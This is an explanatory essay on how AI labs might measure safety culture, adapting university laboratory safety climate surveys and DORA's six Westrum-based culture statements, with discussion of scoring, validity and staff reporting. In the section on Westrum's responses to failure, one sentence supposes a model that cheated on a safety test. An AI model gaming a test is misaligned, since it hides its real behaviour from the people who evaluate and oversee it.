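# University laboratory safety surveys and DORA culture items as models for measuring safety culture at AI labs

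## What a safety culture survey measures and why AI labs might borrow one

A safety culture survey is a questionnaire in which staff describe how their organisation handles danger. Researchers have written dozens over the past few decades for factories, hospitals and many other workplaces. Universities began surveying their research laboratories after accidents there killed or disabled people.

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no established safety culture questionnaire of their own, but they could borrow one from university laboratories or software teams. University laboratories have a family of safety surveys for people who work with chemical, biological or physical hazards. Software teams have six statements about workplace culture from DORA, a research programme that studies how teams build and run software.

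### From answers to a score

Safety culture means the shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation handles danger. A questionnaire cannot measure most of that, because people do not report assumptions they have never noticed making. It can measure safety climate at a given moment. *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) defines safety climate as employees' shared perceptions of the priority their workplace gives to safety. Most "safety culture surveys" are therefore really climate surveys. The Health Foundation, a British charity, warns healthcare organisations that a survey used once and in isolation is "just a snapshot", and advises them to repeat it and combine it with other measures.

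The mechanics are simple. Each statement or question in the survey is an item, and respondents usually mark how far they agree with it. In *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026), a study of staff at a global organisation that serves safety-critical industries, the scale ran from 1 for "Strongly Disagree" to 5 for "Strongly Agree". Researchers then average several items into one score. Someone who answers six items with 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 2 gets 22/6, or about 3.7. (If an item has negative wording, such as "people here hide mistakes", the researcher flips its answers first, so that a high number always means the same thing.)

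Surveys ask several questions about safety climate because nobody can observe it directly, and the answer to any one question also reflects its wording and the respondent's mood. Averaging the answers cancels out some of this error. *Safety First* (2026), a study of AI adoption at work, scored psychological safety as the mean of 11 questions. Psychological safety is roughly how comfortable people feel taking risks in front of colleagues, such as by offering a half-formed idea.

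An item also has a referent, the person or group it asks about, such as "I", "my team", "my organization" or "senior leaders". The choice of referent changes what the score measures. Beus and colleagues pooled 1,504 items from 62 existing safety climate measures and kept 133. They cut "I regularly contribute to our safety efforts" because it describes the respondent, whereas climate is a property of the group. They also cut "My job is hazardous", which describes the work but not whether anyone takes the hazard seriously.

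The choice of group also matters, because an engineer may trust their teammates but distrust the executives who set launch dates, and a score that combines the two would hide the difference. Beus and colleagues focused on the workgroup, since people deal most often with their immediate supervisor and teammates. Averaging a group's answers smooths out individual quirks, but it only makes sense if members broadly agree. If half a team answers 1 and half answers 5, the mean of 3 doesn't reflect anyone's view. In Beus and colleagues' data, the link between safety climate and past incidents was nearly twice as strong for workgroups as for individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence for using group scores.

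### Internal consistency and validity

Before averaging items, researchers check that they belong together. Internal consistency is how closely the items of one scale move together: whether people who agree with one also tend to agree with the rest. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose average correlation with each other is r, and whose answers are about equally spread out, it is

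alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For six items with an average correlation of 0.5, the numerator of the alpha formula is 6 × 0.5 = 3 and the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so alpha is 3/3.5, or about 0.86. Researchers commonly treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable.

Real scales can have much lower alphas. A six-item scale on careful use of email in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* had an alpha of 0.408, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.10. The items are so weakly related that it is hard to say what their average means.

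Adding items also raises alpha, even if the items are no more closely related. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.2 have an alpha of 4/4.8, or 0.83, almost the same as the six strongly related items above. A high alpha may therefore reflect little more than a long questionnaire, or one that repeats the same question in slightly different words. Beus and colleagues removed 428 exact or near duplicates from their item pool.

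The bigger limitation is that the formula uses only k and r, so a high alpha shows that the items measure something in common but not that they measure safety. Six questions about an unrelated topic, such as office coffee, could also reach 0.86. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) used a seven-item psychological safety scale with an alpha of .95. One of its items is "It is safe to take a risk on this team", but the risk in question is embarrassment or rejection. A team could score near the top while running experiments that endanger other people.

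That second question is about validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. Some of the evidence comes from checking each item against a definition, as Beus and colleagues did when they sorted their pool of items. More comes from comparing scores with events. They compared workgroup scores with safety incidents that the organisations had recorded before and after the survey, and found that groups with a better safety climate had fewer incidents. The later incidents are more informative, because an earlier accident may itself have lowered the score. Even so, validating a measure against workplace injuries does not make it valid for an AI lab, where the events of concern are different.

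### What an AI lab does

An AI lab's main product is a model, a very large program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. Training begins with weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips, and further rounds turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. During and after training, staff measure what the model can do, try to provoke bad behaviour, and look for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Labs often use a model internally, for instance to write code or run experiments, before any customer sees it. This internal stage may have looser rules. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies what testing they require before broad internal deployment, one answer option was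 that they had no formal risk management requirements. The lab then releases the model to the public through an app, a paid connection for other companies' software, or a download of the model itself, and continues to monitor it for misuse and failures. A lab can place a release gate between any two of these stages, which stops a model from moving to wider use until a named person or body approves it.

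A climate survey would cover what happens to people at each of these points, such as whether a researcher who finds a worrying test result the day before a launch reports it, and whether anyone with authority over the launch listens.

### How outsiders judge AI lab culture now

Outsiders currently assess AI labs mostly by reading their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are corporate policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, applied 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 0% means the framework does not mention the subject and 50% means it covers the subject moderately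 well, with important gaps. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed the scores across companies.

Two of the criteria concern safety culture. "Risk culture" requires a commitment to build such a culture, or components of one such as risk training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" requires clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees raise non-compliance. Together with a third criterion, on the tone that leaders set, they make up 10% of the governance score. Governance is a quarter of the total, so the three culture criteria count for 2.5% of a company's overall score.

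xAI, the company behind the Grok models, received 50% for risk culture, a score only NVIDIA beat. The stated reason was that its framework "uniquely includes mentions of surveys of employees". This looks like just the kind of evidence a safety culture survey would provide, so it is worth checking what the survey is about. The August 2025 framework from xAI (2025) describes it in a single line, as a survey of employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI", with capability gains and benchmark results as the examples. (A benchmark is a standard test of what models can do.)

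That is a forecasting survey, and nothing in the line concerns safety or whether staff feel able to object to a launch. xAI also lists it among types of information it "may publish", which is a weak commitment. xAI kept the line word for word in its version of 30 December 2025 and issued a further version in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

Staff forecasts have some bearing on risk, since a company that expects a sudden jump in capabilities can prepare for it. But 50% seems too generous to me on the study's own scale. A score of 10% would lower xAI's average across the three culture criteria from 58% to 45% and move it from second to third among the twelve companies, behind the Emirati company G42. Oddly, the same August framework does mention safety culture elsewhere. In it, xAI says that after a serious incident it may examine whether changes to "systemic factors (for example, safety culture)" could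 have prevented the incident. A climate survey would let the company examine its safety culture before an incident happens.

The speak-up scores have a related problem. Anthropic got 90%, partly for promising protection from retaliation and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, while six companies got 0%. A zero means the framework has no relevant text. The company may still have a good reporting channel described in another document, and a company with 90% may have one that nobody trusts. Stelling and colleagues assess commitments at face value and say that they may underrate companies with strong practices and sparse documentation, or overrate those that promise well and follow through badly. Their method is reasonable for studying promises but weak for studying culture.

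The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) draws on more kinds of evidence. An expert panel grades seven companies on 33 indicators, one of which covers reporting culture and whistleblowing track record. The institute also sends a questionnaire, with 15 questions on whistleblowing policies, to each company rather than to a sample of its staff. A company can describe its policy accurately without knowing whether employees would dare to use it.

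European rules come closest to asking for a staff survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. One of its example indicators of a healthy risk culture is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's framework. The Code supplies no questionnaire, so each company that wants to show this indicator has to write its own survey items, which would make results hard to compare between companies.

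Safety teams and auditors at AI labs may soon have a use for these surveys too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to set up in-house teams and bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and the announced task is to monitor models, with no mention of culture. Still, an auditor who wants to know whether the internal controls work would do well to ask the people who operate them, and using a tested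 questionnaire would take less work than writing a new one.

I expect some trouble if AI labs make these surveys mandatory. The Health Foundation advises against mandating culture surveys because they open up discussion when staff are engaged in them, but not when managers or regulators order them. Employees who know that an auditor or a board will see the scores have a reason to answer more or less favorably than they really think.

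### Why these two models

University laboratory surveys may suit AI labs because research is organised in similar ways in both. In a university, a principal investigator, the academic who heads a research group, typically chooses the problems, recruits the people and sets the group's working habits, while the safety office oversees the work from outside the group. The research is open-ended, so written procedures tend to lag behind what people are doing. Research leads at AI labs also often have wide freedom over which experiments to run, nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do until it exists, and a central safety team may depend on research groups to report what they have found. A survey designed to detect whether a group head takes safety seriously would clearly be useful there.

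The case for using DORA's items is that much of an AI lab's daily work is software engineering. Staff write code, review one another's changes, keep large computing systems running and release new versions to users. In its framework, xAI proposes to track the share of pull requests that its models generate. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it is added. Stelling and colleagues quote NVIDIA's framework on building risk awareness into the work of "engineers, researchers and product managers". Apart from researchers, these are common jobs at any software company, and most of the people who have answered the DORA statements work in similar ones.

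## What university laboratory safety surveys ask and what they have found

### The accidents behind the surveys

On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working with a large quantity of tert-butyllithium, which catches fire in air. It spilled and ignited her clothes, and she died in hospital three weeks later. In *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, Ménard and Trant (2020) trace the causes beyond her technique. Sangji was not wearing a lab coat, but university policy did not officially require one. Her supervisor knew she had little experience working independently and had not trained her to handle chemicals of this kind. A postdoctoral researcher who may have advised her did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's safety instructions. In the 14 months before the fire, UCLA had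 also failed to tell the state regulator about two similar accidents in other research groups.

In January 2010 an explosion at Texas Tech University badly injured Preston Brown, a graduate student. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the students involved had made about a hundred times the amount of an explosive compound that their group informally allowed. It also found that the university did not consistently record earlier incidents or pass on their lessons.

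People in these research groups probably knew much of this beforehand. A questionnaire could have shown that newcomers were getting no training, or that nobody discussed near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

In 2012 the American Chemical Society published a report on safety culture in universities. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), written by experts in chemistry, laboratory safety and university administration, looks at how academic rank, pressure for results and competition affect safety in research groups. All three exist at AI labs too. At EPFL, a Swiss technical university, two accidents in 2005 injured nobody but caused heavy financial losses, according to *Measuring the safety climate of academic laboratories to improve safety behaviours* (Stricker, Gerweck and Meyer, 2019). EPFL then made every research unit appoint a safety coordinator,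 and its researchers later began measuring safety climate.

### What the questionnaires ask

*A multi-site pilot test study to measure safety climate*, Gutierrez's 2011 doctoral dissertation, presented one of the first safety questionnaires written for universities and led to a journal paper in 2013. The questionnaire covers the whole university workplace, and 971 people at five US universities answered it online. The average score was 3.92 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is hard to interpret alone because nobody knows what score corresponds to an acceptable number of accidents. The ranking of the questionnaire's dimensions is more useful. The two lowest were "acknowledgement of safety performance" and "department and supervisor's safety commitment", both of which are close to the respondents' daily work.

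Gutierrez also sent the results to the safety professionals at the five universities, who found them useful, relevant and accurate. Their response is a reasonable check against nonsensical results, but it is weak evidence that the questionnaire is valid, because they could only compare the scores with impressions they already had.

The University of Maryland (2021) has published items from a survey from about the time of *Safe Science*. Researchers respond to statements such as "Lessons learned from lab accidents and/or near misses are discussed in my lab" and "I feel comfortable reporting safety issues even if it costs money or delays research". Other items cover fear of reprisal and whether people treat safety mistakes as a chance to learn or a reason to blame.

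Several of these items come in two versions. For example, researchers rate their own comfort with reporting a problem, while principal investigators rate whether they encourage reporting. For each item, Maryland reports the overall percentage of positive answers and the difference between principal investigators and researchers. It sorts the percentages into bands from 85% and above down to below 65%, and the differences into bands from at most 10 percentage points to more than 20. This scoring method is simple and shows where the two groups disagree.

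Other questionnaires target narrower groups. The *Chemistry laboratory safety climate survey* (CLASS), by Marin, Muñoz-Osuna and colleagues (2019), measures students' perceptions of safety. Students' views are useful because they are often the least experienced people in a university laboratory and have the least say over how it runs, but students resemble an AI lab's paid specialists less than the other groups surveyed do. In *Development and validation of biosafety climate scale*, Mareedu (2021) built a scale for biological laboratories at US public universities and surveyed both researchers and the professionals who oversee their safety.

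Mareedu used factor analysis, the standard method for deciding which survey items belong together. If people who praise their supervisor's attitude to safety also tend to say that safety information is easy to find, researchers treat both answers as signs of one underlying factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to that factor. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groupings from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests how well groupings chosen in advance fit the data, ideally using answers from different people.

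### How the EPFL model produces a single number

The EPFL model uses both kinds of analysis. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part I* (Jung and Meyer, 2023) presents the model, and Jung's doctoral thesis, *Safety risk management in University laboratories* (2023), gives the full details. Students, researchers, technicians and managers at 12 universities, mostly in Europe, submitted about 2,500 responses. Jung kept 993 after removing incomplete questionnaires and responses from people who did not work in a laboratory.

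Jung split these at random into groups of 493 and 500. The theoretical model had 25 items. An exploratory analysis of the first group kept 21 of them in four factors, with an alpha of 0.67, slightly below the usual 0.7. That structure fitted the second group badly, so Jung dropped more items and merged two factors, leaving 16 items in three factors. One common measure of fit, on which 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a customary minimum, rose from 0.88 for the four-factor version to 0.91. However, Jung used the second group, which was supposed to be the independent test, to revise the model as well, so the final version still needs to be tested on people whose answers didn't help shape it.

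Each item has three to five possible answers, each scored 1, 2 or 3. For instance, working alone almost every day scores 1, and working alone a couple of times a year scores 3. The table shows how much each item counts.

| Factor | Weight in the total | Items, with their weights within the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Current working situation | 0.462 | Importance of safety (0.318), working alone (0.227), weekly hours of experiments (0.168), safety training (0.150), whether the laboratory is a safe environment (0.136) |
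| Respondent's background | 0.167 | Occupation (0.409), years of laboratory experience (0.284), usefulness of previous experience (0.205), time at the university (0.102) |
| Resources and management | 0.371 | Safety information (0.204), supervisor's commitment (0.160), protective equipment (0.144), view of safety rules (0.144), accident reporting system (0.141), response to rule-breaking (0.122), condition of equipment (0.086) |

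To score a factor, multiply each answer by its weight, add up the results and divide by 3, the highest possible answer. The overall safety climate score, SC, then combines the three factor scores:

SC = 0.462 × F1 + 0.167 × F2 + 0.371 × F3

It runs from 0.33, when every answer scores 1, to 1.

Jung works through the example of a PhD student who does experiments for more than 40 hours a week and works alone almost every day. The student's answers on the first factor score 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2, listed in the table's order with training before the safe-environment item. The weighted sum is about 1.60, and dividing by 3 gives 0.53, which the thesis prints as 0.54. The other two factors come to 0.86 and 0.90. Jung reports an overall score of 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.73, and therefore calls the safety climate good. But the published formula gives 0.727, which falls just inside the middle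 band.

This rounding error is small, but the verdict depends on it. More seriously, the student's score on the first factor is below 0.57, which is "very low" by Jung's own cut-offs. The thesis does recommend that the student spend fewer days working alone, but someone who saw only the overall score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Jung calculated the weights from the factor loadings, so an item counts for more if it correlates strongly with the rest of its factor, whether or not it is related to accidents. Multiplying the two levels of weights shows that the respondent's occupation, such as student or technician, counts for slightly more of the total (0.167 × 0.409, or about 0.068) than the supervisor's commitment to safety (0.371 × 0.160, or about 0.059).

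Beus and colleagues define safety climate in terms of perceptions, so job title should not be part of the score. A research group that replaced its newcomers with veterans could raise its score by up to 0.11 through the background factor alone, even if its habits stayed the same. That increase is more than two-thirds of the distance between the "very low" and "good" cut-offs. Experience may well make accidents less likely, so there's a case for including it in a risk assessment, but calling the result a safety climate score is confusing.

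Jung built the score as an input to LARA+D, a risk assessment tool that estimates how likely an accident is in a particular experiment. One or two of the people running the experiment can answer the questions, but Jung recommends asking several people when judging a whole group.

### Seniors and juniors give different answers

The best-known survey of this kind covered roughly 2,400 scientists and had almost 100 questions. The Center for Laboratory Safety, which UCLA set up in 2011 after Sangji's death, commissioned it with BioRAFT, a safety software company. The first results appeared in Nature Publishing Group's *Lab Safety 2012 Published Topline* and in a January 2013 article from *Nature* that Scientific American reprinted as *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*. The organisers emailed people who had registered on nature.com, along with research leaders, whom they encouraged to pass the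 survey on. The respondents are therefore not a random sample of scientists, and the percentages are rough.

About 86% of respondents believed that their laboratories were safe places to work, yet just under half had been injured. The injuries ranged from animal bites to chemical inhalation, and most were minor. Only 60% said they had received safety training on the specific hazards they worked with.

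Junior and senior scientists gave different accounts of safety in their laboratories. About 40% of juniors said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of seniors. About 36% of seniors said safety took precedence over all other priorities, but only 12% of juniors did. The juniors were probably in a better position to know, since more than half of them worked over 40 hours a week, compared with only a fifth of seniors.

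*Safety climate in university laboratories. Part II*, the companion to the EPFL paper, found the same pattern in Europe. Supervisors rated laboratory safety, management commitment and awareness higher than other respondents did, and the paper concludes that surveys aimed at supervisors are not representative. An AI lab that surveyed only its research leads would also risk getting unrepresentative results.

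Supervisors can be hard to survey. For *Surveying the Safety Culture of Academic Laboratories*, Faulconer, Dixon and colleagues (2020) tried to survey the principal investigators and laboratory supervisors at one private US university, but the university had no list of them. After contacting 42 department chairs, programme chairs and administrators, they identified 52 people, of whom eight replied. All eight had been in touch with safety staff within the previous year, which suggests that the survey reached the people already most engaged with safety. Even in this group, confidence was a poor guide to knowledge. Every respondent felt able to choose suitable protective equipment, but half were unsure whether the eye protection in their own work area suited its hazards.

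Supervisors' ratings may also be high because they don't hear about every accident or injury. Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?* reports that 26% of junior researchers in the 2,400-scientist survey had an injury they did not report to their supervisor or principal investigator. Ménard and Trant cite other studies in which 25–38% of laboratory personnel had been involved in an unreported accident or injury.

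These percentages are shares of everyone in the group, including people with nothing to report, so the share of injured people who did not report an injury must be higher. If juniors in the 2,400-scientist survey had injuries about as often as respondents overall, roughly half of the injured juniors had not told their supervisor about at least one injury. Many of the unreported injuries were presumably small cuts, but a principal investigator who learns only of the injuries that people choose to report will think the laboratory is safer than it is.

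### Risky work in a safe laboratory

*From Survey to Action* (Raju, Utrecht and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of Cincinnati, shows that even simple survey answers can be hard to interpret. A council of faculty members, safety officials, a research staff member and a graduate student wrote the questionnaire and revised its wording several times, but did not pilot it on a separate sample. The study covers only the 245 of 1,340 respondents who worked in a laboratory. Of these, 40% were faculty and 35% were graduate students. Most items asked about practices, such as whether the laboratory used written procedures, and the researchers did not combine them into a scale.

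Respondents described the risk of their laboratory's work in their own words, and the researchers classed 48% of the 231 usable descriptions as low risk, 43% as moderate and 9% as high. When asked, 96% of respondents said their laboratory was safe, so at least 48% must have described moderate or high risk and still called their laboratory safe.

Raju and colleagues suggest that this reflects normalization of risk, in which people who face a hazard every day stop seeing it as dangerous. That does happen, and it is worrying, but there is a more ordinary explanation, which is that the first question was about the work and the second was about the laboratory. A chemist who handles a carcinogen in a well-maintained fume hood, with proper gloves and a written procedure, can truthfully describe the work as hazardous and the laboratory as safe.

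Some of the study's other results are evidence against normalization. If routine exposure dulled people's sense of danger, those with more years of experience or longer hours in the laboratory should have been more likely to call it safe. The researchers found no significant association between either factor and calling the laboratory safe. More experienced respondents were less likely to describe their work as low risk, although that trend was not significant.

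This evidence is weak too, because only ten people called their laboratory unsafe. Three worked in low-risk laboratories (about 3% of that group), five in moderate-risk ones (about 5%) and two in high-risk ones (about 10%). The percentages rise with risk, as one would expect if people notice danger, but one or two different answers could change that pattern. Faculty were significantly more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe. They may have normalized the risks, or they may spend too little time in the laboratory to notice them, since faculty made up 72% of the respondents who spent fewer than ten hours a week there.

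The researchers also coded both "handling of carcinogens" and "uncontrolled particle release" as high risk, which makes the results even harder to interpret. The category therefore mixes hazards that may be perfectly controlled with failures of control. The researchers would have needed incident logs or audit findings to choose between the two explanations, and the study used neither.

On balance, the ordinary explanation seems at least as likely as normalization. Comparison with other surveys suggests that the question itself is part of the problem, because whether people call a laboratory safe doesn't seem closely tied to how dangerous the work is. Raju and colleagues cite a Hong Kong survey in which only about 29% of laboratories counted as moderate or high risk, yet 79% of workers called theirs safe. Both the perceived risk and the safety rating were lower than in Cincinnati.

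The near-miss question gives managers more to act on because it asks about a practice. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that their laboratory documented near misses. If close to a third of respondents work where nobody records them, the university knows which practice to fix. Raju and colleagues describe the figure as 68% of laboratories, but the survey was anonymous and several respondents may have come from the same laboratory. The figure also doesn't show how many near misses people wrote down, or whether anyone read the reports.

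### Whether the scores go with injuries

Nobody seems to have shown that university laboratory groups with bad scores on these surveys go on to have more accidents, though this is the most important question about the surveys. Ménard and Trant reviewed the research in 2020 and found no work on the correlation between safety attitudes and safety practices. They concluded that ideas such as safety climate would be of limited use until researchers validated them against accidents, injuries or at least inspection violations.

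Favourable attitudes to safety can exist alongside poor practice. In a small Canadian study that Ménard and Trant describe, 88% of participants called safety a high priority in their laboratories, but 27% never carried out a risk assessment before starting work, and only 40% wore protective equipment at all times. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how safely they work, so actual practice may have been worse.

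The strongest evidence for a link comes from Imke Schröder and colleagues' later analysis of the 2,400-scientist survey. They used only the US responses, from 991 academic, 133 government and 120 industry workers. According to a UCLA announcement, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), the main result was that 72% of junior academic researchers whose principal investigators did not actively support safety reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries. The figure was 36% where the principal investigator actively checked on safety.

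Schröder warned that the relationship was "not necessarily causal", and a difference that large could arise even if better supervision prevented no injuries. People who have seen colleagues get hurt may judge their boss more harshly afterwards. Large research groups also have more injuries to witness, and their principal investigators have less time for each member. The percentages look surprisingly high, given that only 30% of all respondents to the original survey had witnessed at least one major injury, so they may describe a narrower group.

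In the EPFL data, by contrast, answers to Jung's question about accidents in the respondent's current laboratory had almost no correlation with the supervisor's commitment to safety (0.056) or the level of safety training (−0.007), and only a weak correlation with the belief that the laboratory was safe (0.199). Jung later removed the accident items from the model because their loadings were low and safety experts doubted that the answers would reflect reality. As a result, the final score, which helps LARA+D estimate the probability of an accident, contains no information about accidents.

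These two results don't flatly contradict each other, because Schröder's team compared laboratories at opposite ends of a scale and counted only repeated major injuries, while Jung correlated answers across the whole range. But anyone who cites the 72% and 36% as proof that safety climate predicts injuries should also cite Jung's 0.056.

Hong, Yang and Qu (2026), in *Direct and indirect associations of management support with compliance*, surveyed 510 users of university biomedical laboratories in China, nearly 94% of them undergraduates. Respondents who saw more support from management also reported following safety policies more closely, partly because they had more trust in the organisation and more confidence in their own skills. Counting both direct and indirect links, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived support went with a rise of about 0.78 standard deviations in reported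 compliance. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because each person rated both support and compliance in one sitting, and a generally positive mood or a wish to please would raise both ratings. The study did not measure injuries.

This gap is understandable because serious accidents are rare. Gutierrez proposed a climate survey partly to evaluate safety programmes where there are few outcomes to observe. If a university has 100 research groups and ten recorded injuries a year, at least 90 groups will have no recorded injuries that year, including most of those with a poor safety climate. A single university would therefore need many years of data to see a pattern. Pooling data across universities would help, but Ménard and Trant found no comprehensive dataset of accidents or near misses in academic laboratories.

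Unreported injuries make the problem worse. Groups where people feel free to speak up report more of their injuries than groups where people are afraid to, so a study that compared climate scores with recorded injuries could find that a better climate went with more recorded injuries. Beus and colleagues found that it went with fewer, but they studied other kinds of workplace, where reporting habits may be different.

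Inspections avoid some of these problems, because inspectors can count violations whether or not anyone reports them, and violations are far more common than serious injuries. According to Scientific American, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by the anthropologist Susan Silbey planned to use seven years of inspection records to track changes in safety culture. A sensible next study would compare such records with climate scores from the same research groups.

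## What the DORA culture items ask and what their scores predict

DORA's six culture statements are much shorter than the university surveys, and none of them concerns injuries, equipment or supervisors. But the idea behind them comes from research on accidents, so an AI lab that used them to study safety would be applying that idea in its original field.

### Westrum's three types of organisation

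*A typology of organisational cultures* (Westrum, 2004) sorts organisations by how they handle information, especially information suggesting that something is wrong. Westrum, a sociologist, first developed the typology in 1988 and applied it to medicine in this paper. Failures of information flow contribute to many major accidents, and the way information flows also reveals a good deal about how people cooperate. Leaders shape that flow because staff learn what matters from what their leaders reward and punish.

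In a pathological organisation, leaders care most about personal power, so people hoard information or use it against rivals. In 2003, for example, the chief actuary of the US Medicare programme produced budget estimates that the administration disliked, and the head of his bureau threatened to fire him if he talked about them. In a bureaucratic organisation, leaders care about rules and departmental territory, so information travels through the standard channels even when they are too slow. On 11 September 2001, for example, the New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse but did not get the warning to the firefighters inside.

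In a generative organisation, leaders care about the mission. People get information to whoever needs it, through a back channel if necessary. (The name has nothing to do with generative AI.)

Westrum also lists six ways an organisation can respond to a sign of trouble:

- **Suppression:** punishing or silencing the person who raises the problem.
- **Encapsulation:** isolating that person, so that nobody hears the message.
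- **Public relations:** explaining the problem away.
- **Local fix:** repairing the one case that came to light.
- **Global fix:** repairing the problem wherever it exists.
- **Inquiry:** looking for the underlying cause.

Suppose an AI lab finds that a model cheated on a safety test. Repairing that test would be a local fix, and checking every other test for the same weakness would be a global fix. Inquiry would mean asking why training produced a model that cheats.

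Westrum associates suppression with pathological organisations, and global fixes and inquiry with generative ones. Bureaucratic organisations tend towards encapsulation, public relations and local fixes. For example, after an ATR-72 airliner crashed in Italy, the French aviation industry pressed for a report that avoided blame, and no worldwide alert followed. A second ATR-72 later crashed in Illinois, possibly because of the same unresolved fault.

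Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts did much better in 1999. A urologist there noticed two patients who had prostate cancer despite negative biopsies. The hospital audited 279 biopsies and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It then announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more, informed the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

Stories like these make the typology persuasive, but anyone can pick stories that fit. Westrum admits that systematic tests are rare and that the link between culture and safety needs more study before it is definitive. A 1986 study found lower patient mortality in intensive care units where staff cooperated, but a follow-up did not support that finding. Westrum remarks that if culture makes a difference, it should not be so hard to detect.

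The best systematic evidence in the paper is Amy Edmondson's comparison of eight hospital departments. Departments whose nursing supervisors encouraged openness reported far more errors than those whose supervisors insisted on hierarchy, with a tenfold difference between the extremes. This supports the idea that culture affects what people report, but it doesn't show that open departments are safer, since, as Westrum points out, staff fix many errors without reporting them. University laboratories have a similar problem because injuries there also go unreported.

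Westrum cautions that good information flow helps an organisation achieve its goals, whatever those are, and that safety may not be the most important one. This caveat matters even more for AI labs, because a lab could share information very well and use it mainly to release models sooner.

### Six statements and one average

An extract on the website of IT Revolution, a publisher that works with DORA, explains how the typology came to be used in software. It distinguishes the values that members of a group can discuss from more visible signs of culture, such as mission statements and formal procedures. The researchers wanted a model of culture at the level of values. They chose Westrum's partly because of discussions among practitioners of DevOps, in which the people who write software and those who run it work closely together.

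The table pairs each of the six rows of Westrum's typology with the closest statement in DORA's guide to measuring culture. "Bridging" means contact across departmental boundaries, and "cross-functional" collaboration is between people with different jobs, such as developers and security specialists.

| Row | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative | DORA's nearest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
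| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High | On my team, information is actively sought. |
| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained | Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news. |
| Responsibilities | Shirked | Narrow | Risks shared | On my team, responsibilities are shared. |
| Bridging | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged | On my team, cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded. |
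| Response to failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry | On my team, failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system. |
| Novelty | Crushed | Leads to problems | Implemented | On my team, new ideas are welcomed. |

Some of the DORA statements are less demanding than Westrum's generative column. A generative organisation trains people to bring bad news, but the DORA statement requires only that they not be punished for it. Staff at a bureaucracy whose managers thank the messenger and then do nothing could truthfully give that statement the highest score.

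Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"), with 4 as the neutral point. DORA advises showing the six statements together without a title or labels, presumably so that people react to the statements and not to the word "culture". The culture score is the average of the six answers. DORA justifies averaging them by calling the items a latent construct, meaning that they all reflect something that can't be observed directly. It recommends only minor changes to the wording, because larger ones could harm the scale's statistical properties. DORA states in its guide that these properties are good but gives no alpha or other figure.

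A team's average score can hide a problem that a safety survey needs to find. In a hypothetical example, Team A scores 5 on every statement. Team B scores 7 on seeking information, 6 on sharing responsibilities, 2 on not punishing messengers, 5 on cross-functional collaboration, 4 on learning from failures and 6 on welcoming ideas. Both teams average 5.0, but people on Team B seem to expect punishment for bringing bad news. Even a fall from 7 to 1 on the messenger statement would lower a team's average by only one point.

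This could happen even with a high alpha, because a few teams like Team B would barely change alpha. An AI lab could easily avoid the problem by reporting all six scores next to the average.

### "My team" or "my organization"

DORA words the statements to refer sometimes to the respondent's team and sometimes to their organisation. The guide mostly uses "On my team". In the *Survey Questions* for the Core Model, a summary of DORA's better-established findings, every statement follows the words "In my organization". The *Survey Questions* for DORA's 2023 annual report also refer to the organisation.

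In 2025 DORA defined a team as the people someone works with day to day on the same application, even if they report to different managers. An engineer who trusts those colleagues but not the company's executives could answer 7 when asked about the team and 2 when asked about the organisation, and both answers would be useful.

Westrum describes the same situation in hospitals and the military, where an open, effective unit can exist inside a hostile organisation and become a "Cinderella" that others mock and undermine. Such a unit would score well on a survey that used only the team wording, and its main problem would be missed. But with the organisation wording, employees of a company with thousands of staff have to rate the whole company when they have seen only a small part of it, so they must fill in the rest from rumour.

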